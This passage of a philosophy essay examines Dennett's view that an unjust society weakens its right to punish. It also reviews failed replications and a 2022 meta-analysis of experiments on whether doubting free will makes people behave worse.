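Dennett's bargain also requires society to keep its side. In his 2017 reply, Dennett says that the conditions for joining the Moral Agents Club must be balanced by conditions that make it worth joining. He credits his colleague, the American philosopher Erin Kelly, with clarifying this part of his thinking. Kelly describes a dilemma for unjust societies, which can either leave people unprotected from dangerous offenders or imprison offenders who have already suffered serious injustice. She thinks an unjust society can't solve this dilemma.

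Dennett adds that people at the bottom of a very unequal society may be rational to lose respect for laws that penalise them for being there. The police then find it harder to enforce the law, so they become harsher and have more chances to abuse their power, which makes people respect them even less. He would not excuse everyone, since the purpose of the club is to keep people secure. But he endorses Kelly's view that such a society can't fully justify locking people up to defend itself, and owes them compensation. This might include the education, health care and job opportunities it denied them.

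Suppose a man grew up where the school had closed and the police seldom came when his mother called. At thirty he robs a shop, knowing that it is wrong and able to stop himself. He meets all six of Dennett's conditions, and the shopkeeper has good reason to resent him. But the state has little standing to complain that he broke a bargain it hardly kept. Dennett's concession therefore allows that someone can be to blame even when the state's right to punish him is weakened. Dennett accepts that many prisoners come from backgrounds like this, so the concession affects a large share of actual punishment.

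The concession also brings him much closer to Caruso. Detaining people in self-defence, and giving them schooling and health care while they are detained, is a good part of what the quarantine model requires. Caruso draws on Kelly too, but to argue that criminal law isn't designed to account for everything that affects how blameworthy someone is, so a guilty verdict is an unreliable guide to desert. A court can establish that the man robbed the shop without learning much about how hard it was for him to do better.

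### Does doubting free will make people behave worse?

Dennett had some evidence that abolishing desert would do harm. Clark and colleagues quote him as saying in 2012 that there was "mounting empirical evidence" that people who think free will is an illusion behave worse. He cited two experiments that Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler published in 2008. In one, some participants read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick arguing against free will, while others read a passage from the same book that didn't mention it. In the other, participants read and thought about statements for or against free will. In both experiments, those who read the arguments against free will believed in it less and were more willing to cheat on a test.

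Other researchers then linked weaker belief in free will to aggression, prejudice and unhelpfulness. But several teams could not repeat the main findings. In 2017, Andrew Monroe and colleagues found that lowering people's belief in free will had no effect on their moral behaviour, how much they blamed others or how they punished them. Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues reported in 2020 that even changing the belief reliably was hard, and that the link with cheating might be just as doubtful.

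Genschow, Cracco and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*, combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Schooler was one of the authors. They measured effects with a statistic called *g*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, so a *g* of 0.3 is fairly small. The main results were:

| Effect of arguments against free will | Experiments | Average *g* | Statistically significant? |
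|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | 119 | −0.29 | Yes |
| Belief in determinism | 53 | 0.17 | Yes |
| Antisocial behaviour | 23 | 0.33 | Yes, but 0.00 after correction for bias |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 | No |
| Severity of punishment | 9 | −0.15 | No |

Small experiments produce more extreme results by chance, and researchers are more likely to publish the striking ones. The correction deals with this common problem. Here the small experiments tended to find that doubting free will made people behave worse, while the large ones tended to find no effect. The average effect on antisocial behaviour was 0.50 in published experiments and 0.15 in unpublished ones. Few experiments measured cheating, so the true effect on it could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.12 and 0.91. A separate study, *The impact of free will beliefs on implicit learning*, also lowered people's belief in free will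 but found no effect on how they learned patterns of movement.

So Dennett can no longer rely on these experiments, but neither do the experiments show that a society could safely stop blaming people. A participant who reads a few pages by Crick has still grown up among people who hold one another responsible, and her belief shifts only a little. Nobody has compared children raised with blame to children raised without it.

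The same analysis weakens some of Caruso's evidence. Caruso cites a 2014 study in which Azim Shariff and colleagues asked people to sentence a killer who was almost certainly no longer dangerous after treatment. People who had first read a passage by Crick arguing against free will recommended about five years in prison, while the others recommended about ten. Caruso took this as evidence that belief in free will makes people more punitive. But across the nine experiments on punishment that Genschow and colleagues combined, the effect was small and could have been due to chance.

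Boudry suggests why losing the belief might change so little. He imagines that Dennett cheats Caruso out of his half of the royalties from their book, reasoning that a sceptic won't hold him responsible. Boudry bets that Caruso would be as angry as anyone else, would want his money back, and would think that Dennett deserved public disgrace, though Caruso might add that Dennett didn't deserve it in the basic sense.
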